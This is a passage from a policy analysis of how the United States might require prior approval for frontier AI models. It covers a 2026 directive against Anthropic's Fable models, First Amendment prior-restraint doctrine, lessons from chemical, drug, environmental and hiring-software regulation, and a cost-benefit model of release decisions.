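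The order had given agencies until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported, the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell. They did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. (The British institute depends on that kind of sharing for its tests.)

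Since then the administration has publicly focused on a looser arrangement. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. They promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of these promises gives officials a say over whether a model is released. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December and have minimum controls in place by the end of January 2027.

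CNA's report gives no date for publishing the August framework. The framework's contents may instead become public through Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note the law firm sent to clients after the November elections, predicts more congressional oversight of AI companies in the coming year.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Under prior approval, a developer that hears nothing from the regulator cannot release its model, but in the United States it still can. In the earlier example, tests of a coding model on a replica of a hospital's network were inconclusive. If the developer asks the NSA in April whether the model is covered and has heard nothing by 1 June, it may release the model that day. The order provides no penalty for failing to wait.

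The Fable directive, by contrast, required government permission before foreigners could use two named models, and the department refused that permission until it relented. This was prior approval in the strict sense, although it applied to only one company and came after the launch. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because OpenAI held back the model's broad launch while it dealt with the government, even though no published order bound the company.

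The "de facto licensing" claim depends on whether a developer can refuse such a request. On paper it can, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts this as a weakness of the order, because the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. But when OpenAI received its request, Anthropic's models had been off the market for two weeks, and the Center for American Progress infers that the directive now serves as an implicit threat to every developer. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects retaliation against companies that do not submit to the tests.

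The events of June do not establish that, because Anthropic had submitted to tests. It gave the government a preview of the model and worked with officials on the risks, and the department acted anyway. No developer is known to have refused a request, so nobody outside the government can say how it would respond to a refusal. The Fable case may worry developers more than a punishment for refusing would, because it suggests that cooperating before release gives no protection afterwards.

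Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Raw Story's *Trump's bid to blacklist Anthropic as national security threat* reported that a federal judge halted the designation in March and found that the government had violated the First Amendment in an act of political retribution. Litigation over the designation continued. This does not prove that the Commerce Department acted from the same motive, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether it treated Anthropic the same way it would have treated other companies.

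No such public standard exists. People allowed to read the classified test won't find one there, because the test determines which models the government wants to examine, and the order does not specify how much risk is acceptable once it has examined them. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt essentially all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. If that is right, either the department held Fable to a standard it could not apply generally or it knew something it did not tell the company. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, calling the result an "almost vibes-based system".

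An appeal would also be difficult, because the executive order creates no right to one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on civilian export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes Legion's argument that the directive went beyond what the export statute allows. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

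### The critics and the case for a voluntary scheme

Londoño opposes formal preapproval. He expects an AI approval agency to be captured by industry and to punish politically disfavoured companies, and he thinks the process would be too heavy-handed for a fast-moving technology. But he argues that the present arrangement has the same faults and lacks the protections of a formal process. A regulator like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and give reasons that outsiders can criticise, and companies can appeal. In the Fable case, he writes, the claim about the jailbreak came from another private entity, the public learned of it through the press, and nobody in the industry could have expected the remedy.

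The progressive Center for American Progress makes much the same complaint but wants a different remedy. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that one person now controls this power in secret. In its hypothetical examples, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while a rival in which the president's family had invested sold its own. It wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Bills on the subject are before Congress. Anthropic, on the day it lost its models, also wrote that government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a transparent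 statutory process.

Defenders of a voluntary scheme can reply that a statute would lock today's guesses into law. A commentary from AEI, a free-market research institute, argues that standards should emerge from practice, which is slower and messier but keeps adapting, whereas licensing tends to end up protecting established companies from competition. The James Madison Institute adds that the government can get models tested without coercive power. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre since 2024, and other large developers have since agreed to do the same. The James Madison Institute also fears that an agency able to block a model would use that power to demand politically agreeable answers.

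The scheme could also help defenders before anyone has agreed on what counts as safe. Under the order, the NSA could study a model for a month, and hospitals and banks could then fix the flaws this revealed before attackers had the model. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that officials now felt ready to examine models themselves. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot block a product's release.

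This case seems sound for the order as written, but it is much weaker for what happened in June, because the benefits depend on developers trusting that participation is optional and that the results won't be used against them. However, a scheme without enforcement power cannot stop a developer that ignores a serious warning. If the government wants to keep some power in reserve, developers need to know beforehand what would trigger its use.

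### Does the government already have the power?

A president cannot create a permit requirement without authority from the Constitution or a statute. Just Security argued after the order came out that courts would immediately block an attempt to impose one without plausible statutory backing. In the Fable case, the Commerce Department did cite a statute. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department's letter relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

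The essay raises two doubts about this. First, the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, so Anthropic could plausibly claim the exemption. Second, it is unclear what was exported. When a customer in Toronto types a question into Fable, the customer gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the directive as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to cover its mere use.

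A challenger might also invoke the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. A power to decide when frontier models go on sale plausibly qualifies, and the export statute does not mention such models. The government would reply that Congress deliberately wrote broad language for national security. The justices disagree about how far the doctrine applies in that area. When the Court held in February 2026 that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

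The doctrine would not block a new statute that plainly required a licence for defined frontier models. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and developers sell these models across state lines. The constitutional difficulty for such a statute is the First Amendment's protection of speech.

### Is a model speech?

EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same problem as the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s, in litigation that helped establish that "code is speech". The closest precedents gave software publishers only part of what they wanted. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the licensing rule for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The court then withdrew that opinion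 to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts must also consider what the code does when deciding how much regulation to allow. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function.

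A licensing law for AI could touch several different things, and the courts have not treated them alike.

| What the law restricts | Where the courts stand |
|---|---|
| Research papers about a model | Protected speech |
| Source code | Speech, according to appeals courts, though the government may regulate its function |
| Model weights | Undecided |
| Running a model as a service for customers | Undecided |
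| The model's answers | Unsettled; in 2025 a trial judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's answers as speech |

Weights are the hardest item to classify as speech or not. They resemble a machine part because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas. But people publish and study them as they do code, and they exist largely to produce text. A company that publishes its weights probably has a better claim to be speaking than one that sells access to a model on its own servers. But customers who use a chatbot to learn may have their own right to receive its answers, whoever or whatever wrote them.

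Much would also depend on what the regulator tested. If it tested whether a model can break into a network, a court could treat the law as a regulation of function. The government would then normally have to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and burdened no more speech than necessary. If the regulator graded a model's political answers, as China's registration tests do, the law would regulate content, and an American court would almost certainly strike it down if the court regarded the answers as speech.

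### Prior restraint and the *Freedman* safeguards

Courts are more hostile to a ban before publication than to a penalty afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had overcome this presumption, and barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether a risk of mass death justifies a ban on technical information.

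*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) governs standing systems of approval for speech. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Within a short fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, and the court must decide promptly.

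These safeguards reverse the two defining features of prior approval for advanced AI. *Freedman* puts the burden of persuasion on the official and does not let the official block speech by failing to answer. If releasing a model were speech in the same sense as showing a film, Congress could at most require a short pause, after which the government would have to sue. In the hospital case, the regulator would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous, using test results that the model's own makers could not agree about.

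The Supreme Court has been more lenient with permit rules that do not depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit rule for large events in public parks without requiring the *Freedman* procedure. The rule still had to set adequate standards to guide officials and give applicants effective access to a court. The government could fairly argue that a licence based on a model's hacking ability deserves the same treatment. The Fable directive would have trouble meeting even this looser test, if it applies, because the department published no standard for a judge to review.

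If releasing a model is not speech, neither case applies. Congress could then license frontier models much as it licenses medicines, and developers would mainly have the ordinary guarantees of fair procedure to protect them.

Suppose instead that releasing a model counts as speech, and that a statute gives the regulator 30 days to decide, lists the permitted grounds for refusal and lets a rejected developer go straight to court. The statute would probably survive under *Thomas* but would fail under *Freedman*, because the developer has to sue and prove its case.

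## What happened when other fields chose between assessment, notification and approval?

The United States moved from notification to approval for new medicines in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016. Under notification, a regulator's silence counts as consent after a fixed period. After each change, fewer new products reached the market, and regulators demanded more of those that did. How much harm this prevented is harder to establish. Laws that require only an assessment, such as those on American federal projects and on hiring software in New York City, seem to have had a modest effect at best. The European Union's rule for protected habitats is stricter than any of these, since it forbids a project while reasonable doubt remains about its effects.

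None of these changes was a controlled experiment. Budgets, science and governments changed along with the rules, and the medicines law changed two rules at once.

### New chemicals in the United States

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical sent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a notice and could start production 90 days later, unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Since June 2016, the company has had to wait until the agency decides how risky the chemical is and imposes any restrictions it considers necessary. The agency, the industry and the 90-day target stayed the same, so this is about as close as real legislation comes to a test of changing the default from allowing production to blocking it until the agency decides. The test is imperfect because the amended Act also covers reasonably foreseeable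 uses as well as those the company intends.

Before 2016, most new chemicals went to market without a formal decision from EPA. The agency's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* puts the share of notices that received one at about 20 per cent. EPA dropped the rest from further review. Its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* counts 40,151 notices for new chemicals from 1979 to June 2016. Of these, 1,729 led to consent orders, in which a company accepts limits on how it makes or uses the chemical. Another 1,557 led to rules requiring a fresh notice before anyone puts the chemical to a significant new use. Companies withdrew 2,082 more when faced with regulatory action.

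Since the change, the agency has had to decide every case that a company doesn't withdraw. EPA reports that it had closed 2,321 cases by August 2025. It allowed 787 without restrictions and 1,036 with them, and it blocked 23. Companies withdrew the other 475. A federal appeals court has thrown out nine of the orders blocking production.

| | Notification, 1979 to June 2016 | Approval, June 2016 to August 2025 |
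|---|---|---|
| If the agency has not decided after 90 days | The company may begin | The company must wait |
| Cases ending in restrictions or a block | About 8% | About 46% |
| Notices for new chemicals per year | 589 to 657 (2013–15) | 167 to 196 (2019–24) |
| Starts of production per year | 267 to 403 (2013–15) | 85 to 190 (2019–24) |

(The percentages are only roughly comparable. The earlier one is a share of all notices received, and the later one is a share of cases closed, including some for microbes and for new uses of old chemicals.)

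The agency almost never refuses outright and mostly uses its new power to attach conditions. In the 2019 fiscal year it let 267 cases through without restrictions and restricted 79. In 2023, under the same statute, it let 20 through without restrictions and restricted 86. An approval law therefore leaves much to the discretion of whoever applies it. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that Richard Engler, testifying for a coalition of chemical companies at a Senate hearing in March 2026, blamed the law's vague wording. He said the phrase "may present unreasonable risk" had led the agency to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, even biodegradable ones on its own list of safer ingredients.

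The other main effect has been delay. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that in each year from 2017 to early 2022 the EPA finished at most 14 per cent of its new-chemical reviews within 90 days, and usually less than 10 per cent. More than half took over 180 days each year. Hardly any were officially late, because applicants may agree to suspend the review period and almost all had agreed. Applicants can't start production without a favourable decision, so they have little reason to insist on a quick decision that might go against them.

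The queue has barely changed since. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby, counted 453 new chemicals under review in late May 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day limit, and 307 had been under review for more than a year.

EPA officials blame the delays on a lack of staff. The amendments multiplied the number of formal decisions by about five, while the programme's funding stayed roughly level for six years. GAO reports that in June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors, whose work is critical to completing a review. Companies also contributed to the delays by sending missing information late, which meant reviewers had to redo their risk assessments and could add months.

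Reviews of genetically modified microbes show that approval can also be quick. The same Act covers them, with the same 90-day limit and requirement for a decision. In 2021 the agency finished 97 per cent of its microbe reviews on time, against 6 per cent of those for new chemicals. The default rule alone therefore doesn't necessarily cause a backlog. But the comparison doesn't show that the agency could have reviewed chemicals as fast, because it completed only 32 microbe reviews that year and allowed all the microbes without restrictions.

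Industry groups told GAO that the delays hamper innovation and may harm health, because new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace. An environmental health group replied that speed is the wrong measure because the law exists to ensure thorough reviews. The drop in notices is consistent with the industry's complaint, though companies may have been right not to pursue some of the missing chemicals. The published figures cover decisions and production starts but not illnesses avoided, so nobody can say whether the change did more good than harm.

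The same Act has a different default for chemicals already on the market. The agency lists more than 86,000, most of which nobody has evaluated for serious risks, and companies can keep selling them while it evaluates them. It missed nearly all its deadlines for these chemicals too. In April 2022 it proposed a rule on the only type of asbestos still imported, more than five years after it began that evaluation. Delays therefore keep new chemicals off the market while old ones stay on sale, which favors the more harmful products if the old chemicals are worse.

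Congress considered loosening the rule in 2026. According to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*, a Senate draft would have replaced a requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk" with one that it "is not likely to" do so. That would have lowered the standard of proof without changing the default. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Congress then put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached, and extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees only until 11 December.

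The staffing lesson applies directly to AI. If an AI office worked at the pace of EPA's chemical reviews in 2021, when 71 per cent took more than 180 days, a developer that filed its test results on 1 May would probably still be waiting at the end of October. An AI regulator would probably also impose conditions more often than it refused approval, since it could allow a model with added safeguards or for limited customers. Its caseload could be much smaller, because chemical reviewers face hundreds of cases a year, while an AI law could be written to cover a handful of developers. But each case would be harder, and a year's wait could use up most of a model's commercial life.

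### New medicines in the United States

The American medicines law of 1938 followed the deaths of more than a hundred people who had taken an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent. It required a company to submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence that a new drug was safe. The application took effect automatically after 60 days, which the agency could extend to as many as 180, unless the agency objected. The 1962 amendments made the agency's approval necessary. They also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Much of the later argument about the amendments treats these two changes as one.

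Thalidomide prompted the 1962 law, though the older rule had already kept the drug off the American market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Its American distributor applied in 1960 for permission to sell it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the review period. The drug was still under review when the link to birth defects emerged in late 1961, and the company withdrew its application in 1962.

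An article in Regulation (2024), the Cato Institute's magazine, argues that the new law, the 1962 amendments, would not have done better. It quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who thought the amendments "would still not have kept thalidomide off the market". They doubted that the animal tests of the time would have caught the problem. This is a fair point, and it applies to any approval system whose tests miss the harm that matters. But the old rule worked here because one official refused to let the review period expire. A busier or less stubborn reviewer could have let the application take effect by doing nothing. The company had also given pills to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug, and some babies were harmed that way. The 1962 law tightened the rules on experimental use as well.

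#### The drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the amendments. He counted an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year entering the American drug market from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) concluded that patients lost far more by missing out on effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, adds that he put the cost of preventable sickness and death at 300 to 400 million dollars a year. He also estimated that the amendments had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of new drugs that didn't work.

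McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critical comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the same journal two years later. The main difficulties with Peltzman's argument concern cause and value. A fall in new drugs after 1962 may have had other causes, such as the exhaustion of the research leads that had produced so many drugs in the 1950s. Britain offers a partial check, because it did not require proof of effectiveness in those years. The productivity of drug research fell there too, but by less than in the United States, so regulation probably explains only part of the American decline.

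A count of new compounds gives a slight variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Peltzman tried to address this by inferring a drug's value from what people would pay for it, supplemented by expert evaluations. This approach is only as reliable as doctors' and patients' ability to tell which drugs work.

The 1962 law required the FDA to review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938 for effectiveness. By 1984 it had reviewed some 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of these for years. Patients who took them wasted their money and in some cases went without a treatment that would have helped. This is the clearest evidence of harm that the new law avoided, but it mostly measures the benefit of the effectiveness test and doesn't show how many dangerous drugs the change in the default rule kept out.

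#### The beta-blocker delays

Beta-blockers are heart drugs that became a standard treatment for high blood pressure and chest pain. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against AI licensing, uses them as its leading example of delay. The FDA first approved propranolol, a beta-blocker, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure or chest pain until well into the 1970s. The essay cites expert estimates that the delays to propranolol and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

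Such estimates assume that doctors would have given the drug to the right patients as soon as it was legal, and that the benefit found later in trials would have appeared from the start. They also tend to count only the drugs that turned out well. Practolol, another beta-blocker, went on sale in Britain in 1970. It damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The FDA had never approved it, so although American patients lost by waiting for one beta-blocker, they were spared serious harm from another. The net loss from delay may still have been large, but an estimate has to include both effects.

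The essay also explains why officials might err on the side of delay. They get the blame when a drug they approved kills someone, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. This seems right, and an AI regulator would have the same incentives. The essay's comparison of timescales is weaker. It compares the 10 to 15 years a drug takes from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model is often current. Most of the drug's timeline is research and clinical trials, so it doesn't show how long the regulator takes to decide.

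The lessons for AI depend on which half of the 1962 law a legislature copies. The costs Peltzman estimated and the large review of old drugs both concern proof of effectiveness. Proposals for approving frontier models mostly concern safety, and a law that required only evidence of safety would not make developers prove that a chatbot is useful. It would still delay deployment, and officials judging whether the risk was acceptable might want to know the benefits anyway.

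Medicines also differ from AI models in whom they harm. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and doctors can sometimes trace the injury back to it. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients never chose to use the model, and investigators may not learn which one the attacker used. This makes it harder to rely on discovering harm after release and to calculate what an approval system prevented. How well drug approval procedures would suit AI models is a separate question.

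### Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to publish a detailed statement of the likely effects before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, which can include building a dam or licensing a railway. Courts can stop a project if the statement is missing or inadequate, but not because it shows that the project would do too much damage.

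The Supreme Court made this plain in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had allowed a ski resort in a valley in Washington State, and opponents argued that it first needed a complete plan for reducing the harm to a mule deer herd. The justices unanimously disagreed, writing that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed – rather than unwise – agency action". The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if its study had predicted the loss of the entire herd.

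In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) the Court went further in the agencies' favour. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court had ruled that the statement, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, did not cover the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage in enough detail. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, holding that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects that other people would build, and that judges should give agencies broad latitude over what a statement includes.

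Complying with the Act is slow, even though it contains no veto. The White House office that oversees it found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Agencies write long statements partly because opponents can sue over omissions. An assessment duty can therefore delay a project for years and still let it go ahead, however much harm it would do.

It is hard to measure whether these assessments change projects, because nobody can observe the same project without one. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore et al., 2004), a review of research from several countries, found that assessments had a limited influence on whether projects went ahead and how developers designed them. They typically led to modifications, such as moving a road or adding a barrier, and seldom to refusals. Some of the effect comes earlier, when researchers can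 easily miss it. Many American agencies avoid writing a full statement by altering a project until its effects are no longer significant. Developers may also drop their worst ideas if they would have to describe them in public.

An AI assessment law could work in the same way. A developer that had to publish the results of its hospital-network tests might add a safeguard first so that the results looked better. But most of the risk from a frontier model comes from what other people do with it, whereas drilling and refining by other companies are only side effects of a railway. Under the reasoning in *Seven County*, a court might let the developer leave out misuse by customers and by people who steal the model, unless the law expressly required the developer to study it.

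The delay is less likely to recur with AI, because much of it comes from lawsuits by neighbours and environmental groups, and an AI statute need not let outsiders sue. But if no one can challenge an inadequate assessment, the developer has less reason to do it well.

### Protected habitats in the European Union

The EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 also requires an assessment, but it makes permission depend on the result. Under Article 6(3), a national authority may agree to a plan or project that could significantly affect a protected site only after ascertaining that the project will not harm the site's integrity, so doubt about harm counts against approval.

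In the *Waddenzee* case of 2004, the European Court of Justice decided how much scientific doubt is enough to block an approval. Dutch authorities had licensed boats to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea, a protected tidal area on the North Sea coast. Scientists disagreed about whether the dredging did lasting damage to the seabed and the birds that feed there. The Court ruled that authorities may allow an activity only where "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harmful effects. The Dutch government soon ended mechanical cockle dredging in the area and compensated the companies.

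Article 6(4) of the Directive lets a government approve a project despite a negative assessment if there is no alternative and the project serves an overriding public interest, which can be social or economic. The government must then compensate for the damage, for example by creating similar habitat elsewhere. The permitted reasons are narrower for the most endangered habitats. This arrangement separates the scientific finding from the political choice, because a government that wants the project must admit the harm and defend its decision rather than declare the project harmless.

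In practice the strict test has rarely led to refusal. A British government review in 2012 found that England's conservation agency objected on these grounds to fewer than 0.5 per cent of the roughly 26,500 land-use proposals it saw each year. Most proposals probably posed no threat to a protected site, and developers could redesign or move many of those that did, so the figure is weak evidence of how hard the test is for the projects that face it.

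The Dutch nitrogen crisis shows what happens when developers can't avoid the problem. Farms and traffic had already put more nitrogen into many protected sites than their plants could tolerate, so even a small addition could count as harm. Dutch authorities had been granting permits based on nitrogen reductions they expected later. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down that system because the reductions were too uncertain. The ruling left some 18,000 building and infrastructure projects in doubt, most of which would have added very little nitrogen.

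AI regulators could face a similar problem. If models already on the market can help attackers, each new one may add only a little to the danger. A regulator that judged whether the total risk was acceptable might then have to refuse nearly every model, including one no more dangerous than its rivals. A regulator that considered only the added risk might approve a series of models that each add little risk but together add a great deal.

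The Habitats rule would also require refusal in the case of the inconclusive hospital tests, because the testers' disagreement leaves reasonable scientific doubt. But the Directive applies this rule to a particular site with known species and a stated purpose. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and no developer could remove all reasonable doubt about everything that anyone might do with it. The rule could work for AI only if the law listed the harms to be ruled out. The compensation rule has no obvious counterpart for AI, since preventing deaths elsewhere cannot make up for a mass-casualty attack.

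### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is one of the few assessment rules for algorithms with a record to examine. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows that the software favours one group can publish the result and keep using it, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

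Few employers appear to have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its recruiters still make the decisions.

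The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note, the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews of employers. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one.

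The results were weak because officials had trouble spotting violations when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, and applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists civil penalties among the law's tools, but penalties deter little if officials seldom find violations. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to improve.

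Compliance should be easier to check for frontier AI than for hiring software, because a few well-known companies release frontier models publicly, while thousands of employers may use hiring software out of public view. If one of those companies failed to publish a required report, journalists and rivals would notice within days. Internal deployment is more like the New York case, because outsiders may not know that the model exists. The situation is also similar when a developer decides for itself whether a duty applies, for example by judging that a new version is too similar to the old one to need a fresh assessment. An office that waits for complaints or reads only what companies choose to publish would miss the same kinds of cases that New York's department missed.

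## When is it better to require permission first than to act after harm?

Requiring permission makes sense when wrongly releasing a system would do far more damage than wrongly refusing it, and when a check beforehand can change the decision. Even then, a government needs some reason to think that a developer who could be sued would still decide badly on its own.

### The release rule

Suppose that releasing a safe model brings society a benefit *B*, releasing a dangerous one brings a net loss *H*, and withholding a model brings neither. Let *d* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected value of release is (1 − *d*)*B* − *dH*, which is positive only if

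*d* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the loss is as large as the benefit, release is worthwhile whenever the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the chance of danger has to be below 1 per cent.

A check before release is useful if it moves *d* across that line. Suppose that 2 per cent of 1,000 coding models like the one in the hospital example are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Of the 20 dangerous models, 16 fail and 4 pass. Of the 980 safe models, 98 fail and 882 pass. A model that passes therefore has about a 0.45 per cent chance of being dangerous (4 in 886), and a model that fails has about a 14 per cent chance (16 in 114).

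With *B* set at 10, the value per model depends heavily on *H*:

| | *H* = 990 | *H* = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of danger | 1% | 10% |
| Value of releasing untested | −10 | 8.0 |
| Value of releasing only after a pass | 4.86 | 8.46 |
| Value of never releasing | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, releasing without testing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 990, or −10. Releasing only after a pass is worth 0.882 × 10 − 0.004 × 990, or 4.86. In the second column, testing first adds only 0.46, so requiring approval is better only if the losses from testing and delay total less than 0.46.

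That leaves little time for a review. If the benefit builds up evenly over a year, a 19-day delay uses up the whole 0.46, even if the test is free. When *H* is 990, a six-month delay reduces the benefit by about 4.4, but approval is still slightly better than never releasing the model and far better than releasing it untested. A review as slow as EPA's usual chemical review would therefore be barely tolerable for the more dangerous kind of model and impossible to justify for the less dangerous kind.

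This test is also useful only when *H* is between about 61 and 2,200. Below that range, even a model that fails is worth releasing. Above it, even a model that passes is too risky, so a regulator worried about harms that large would need a better test, or safeguards that lower the risk, before it could approve anything.

### Why not rely on lawsuits?

A developer that received all the benefits of releasing a model and paid for all the losses would have an incentive to follow the release rule without being required to. It would test the model and withhold it if it failed. The case for requiring permission therefore depends on how much of the benefits and losses go to others instead of the developer.

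The law professor Steven Shavell set out the standard answer. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) describes firms that can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. A firm that might cause harm *h* ought to weigh the cost of care against *h*. But it may own only *y*, and the chance that anyone sues may be only *q*, so after an accident it expects to pay *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. Unless a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, it takes too little care.

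In a numerical example, a dangerous model would cause a loss of 990. Its developer can pay at most 100 and has an even chance of being sued successfully, so it expects to pay 50. If it applies the release rule with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 50, it will accept a chance of danger up to 16.7 per cent. It would then release a model that had failed the test and had a 14 per cent chance of being dangerous, even though the limit for society is 1 per cent.

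Regulation's weakness in Shavell's model is that the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could cause, so it sets one standard, suited to the average firm. Relatively safe firms then spend too much on care and the riskiest spend too little, whereas under liability each firm decides how much to spend using what it knows about its own risk. Regulation does better than liability if firms have few enough assets or are unlikely enough to be sued, or if they are similar enough for one standard to suit them all. Otherwise liability does better. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) also considers administrative costs, and concludes that ordinary accidents should mostly be left to the courts while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct rules.

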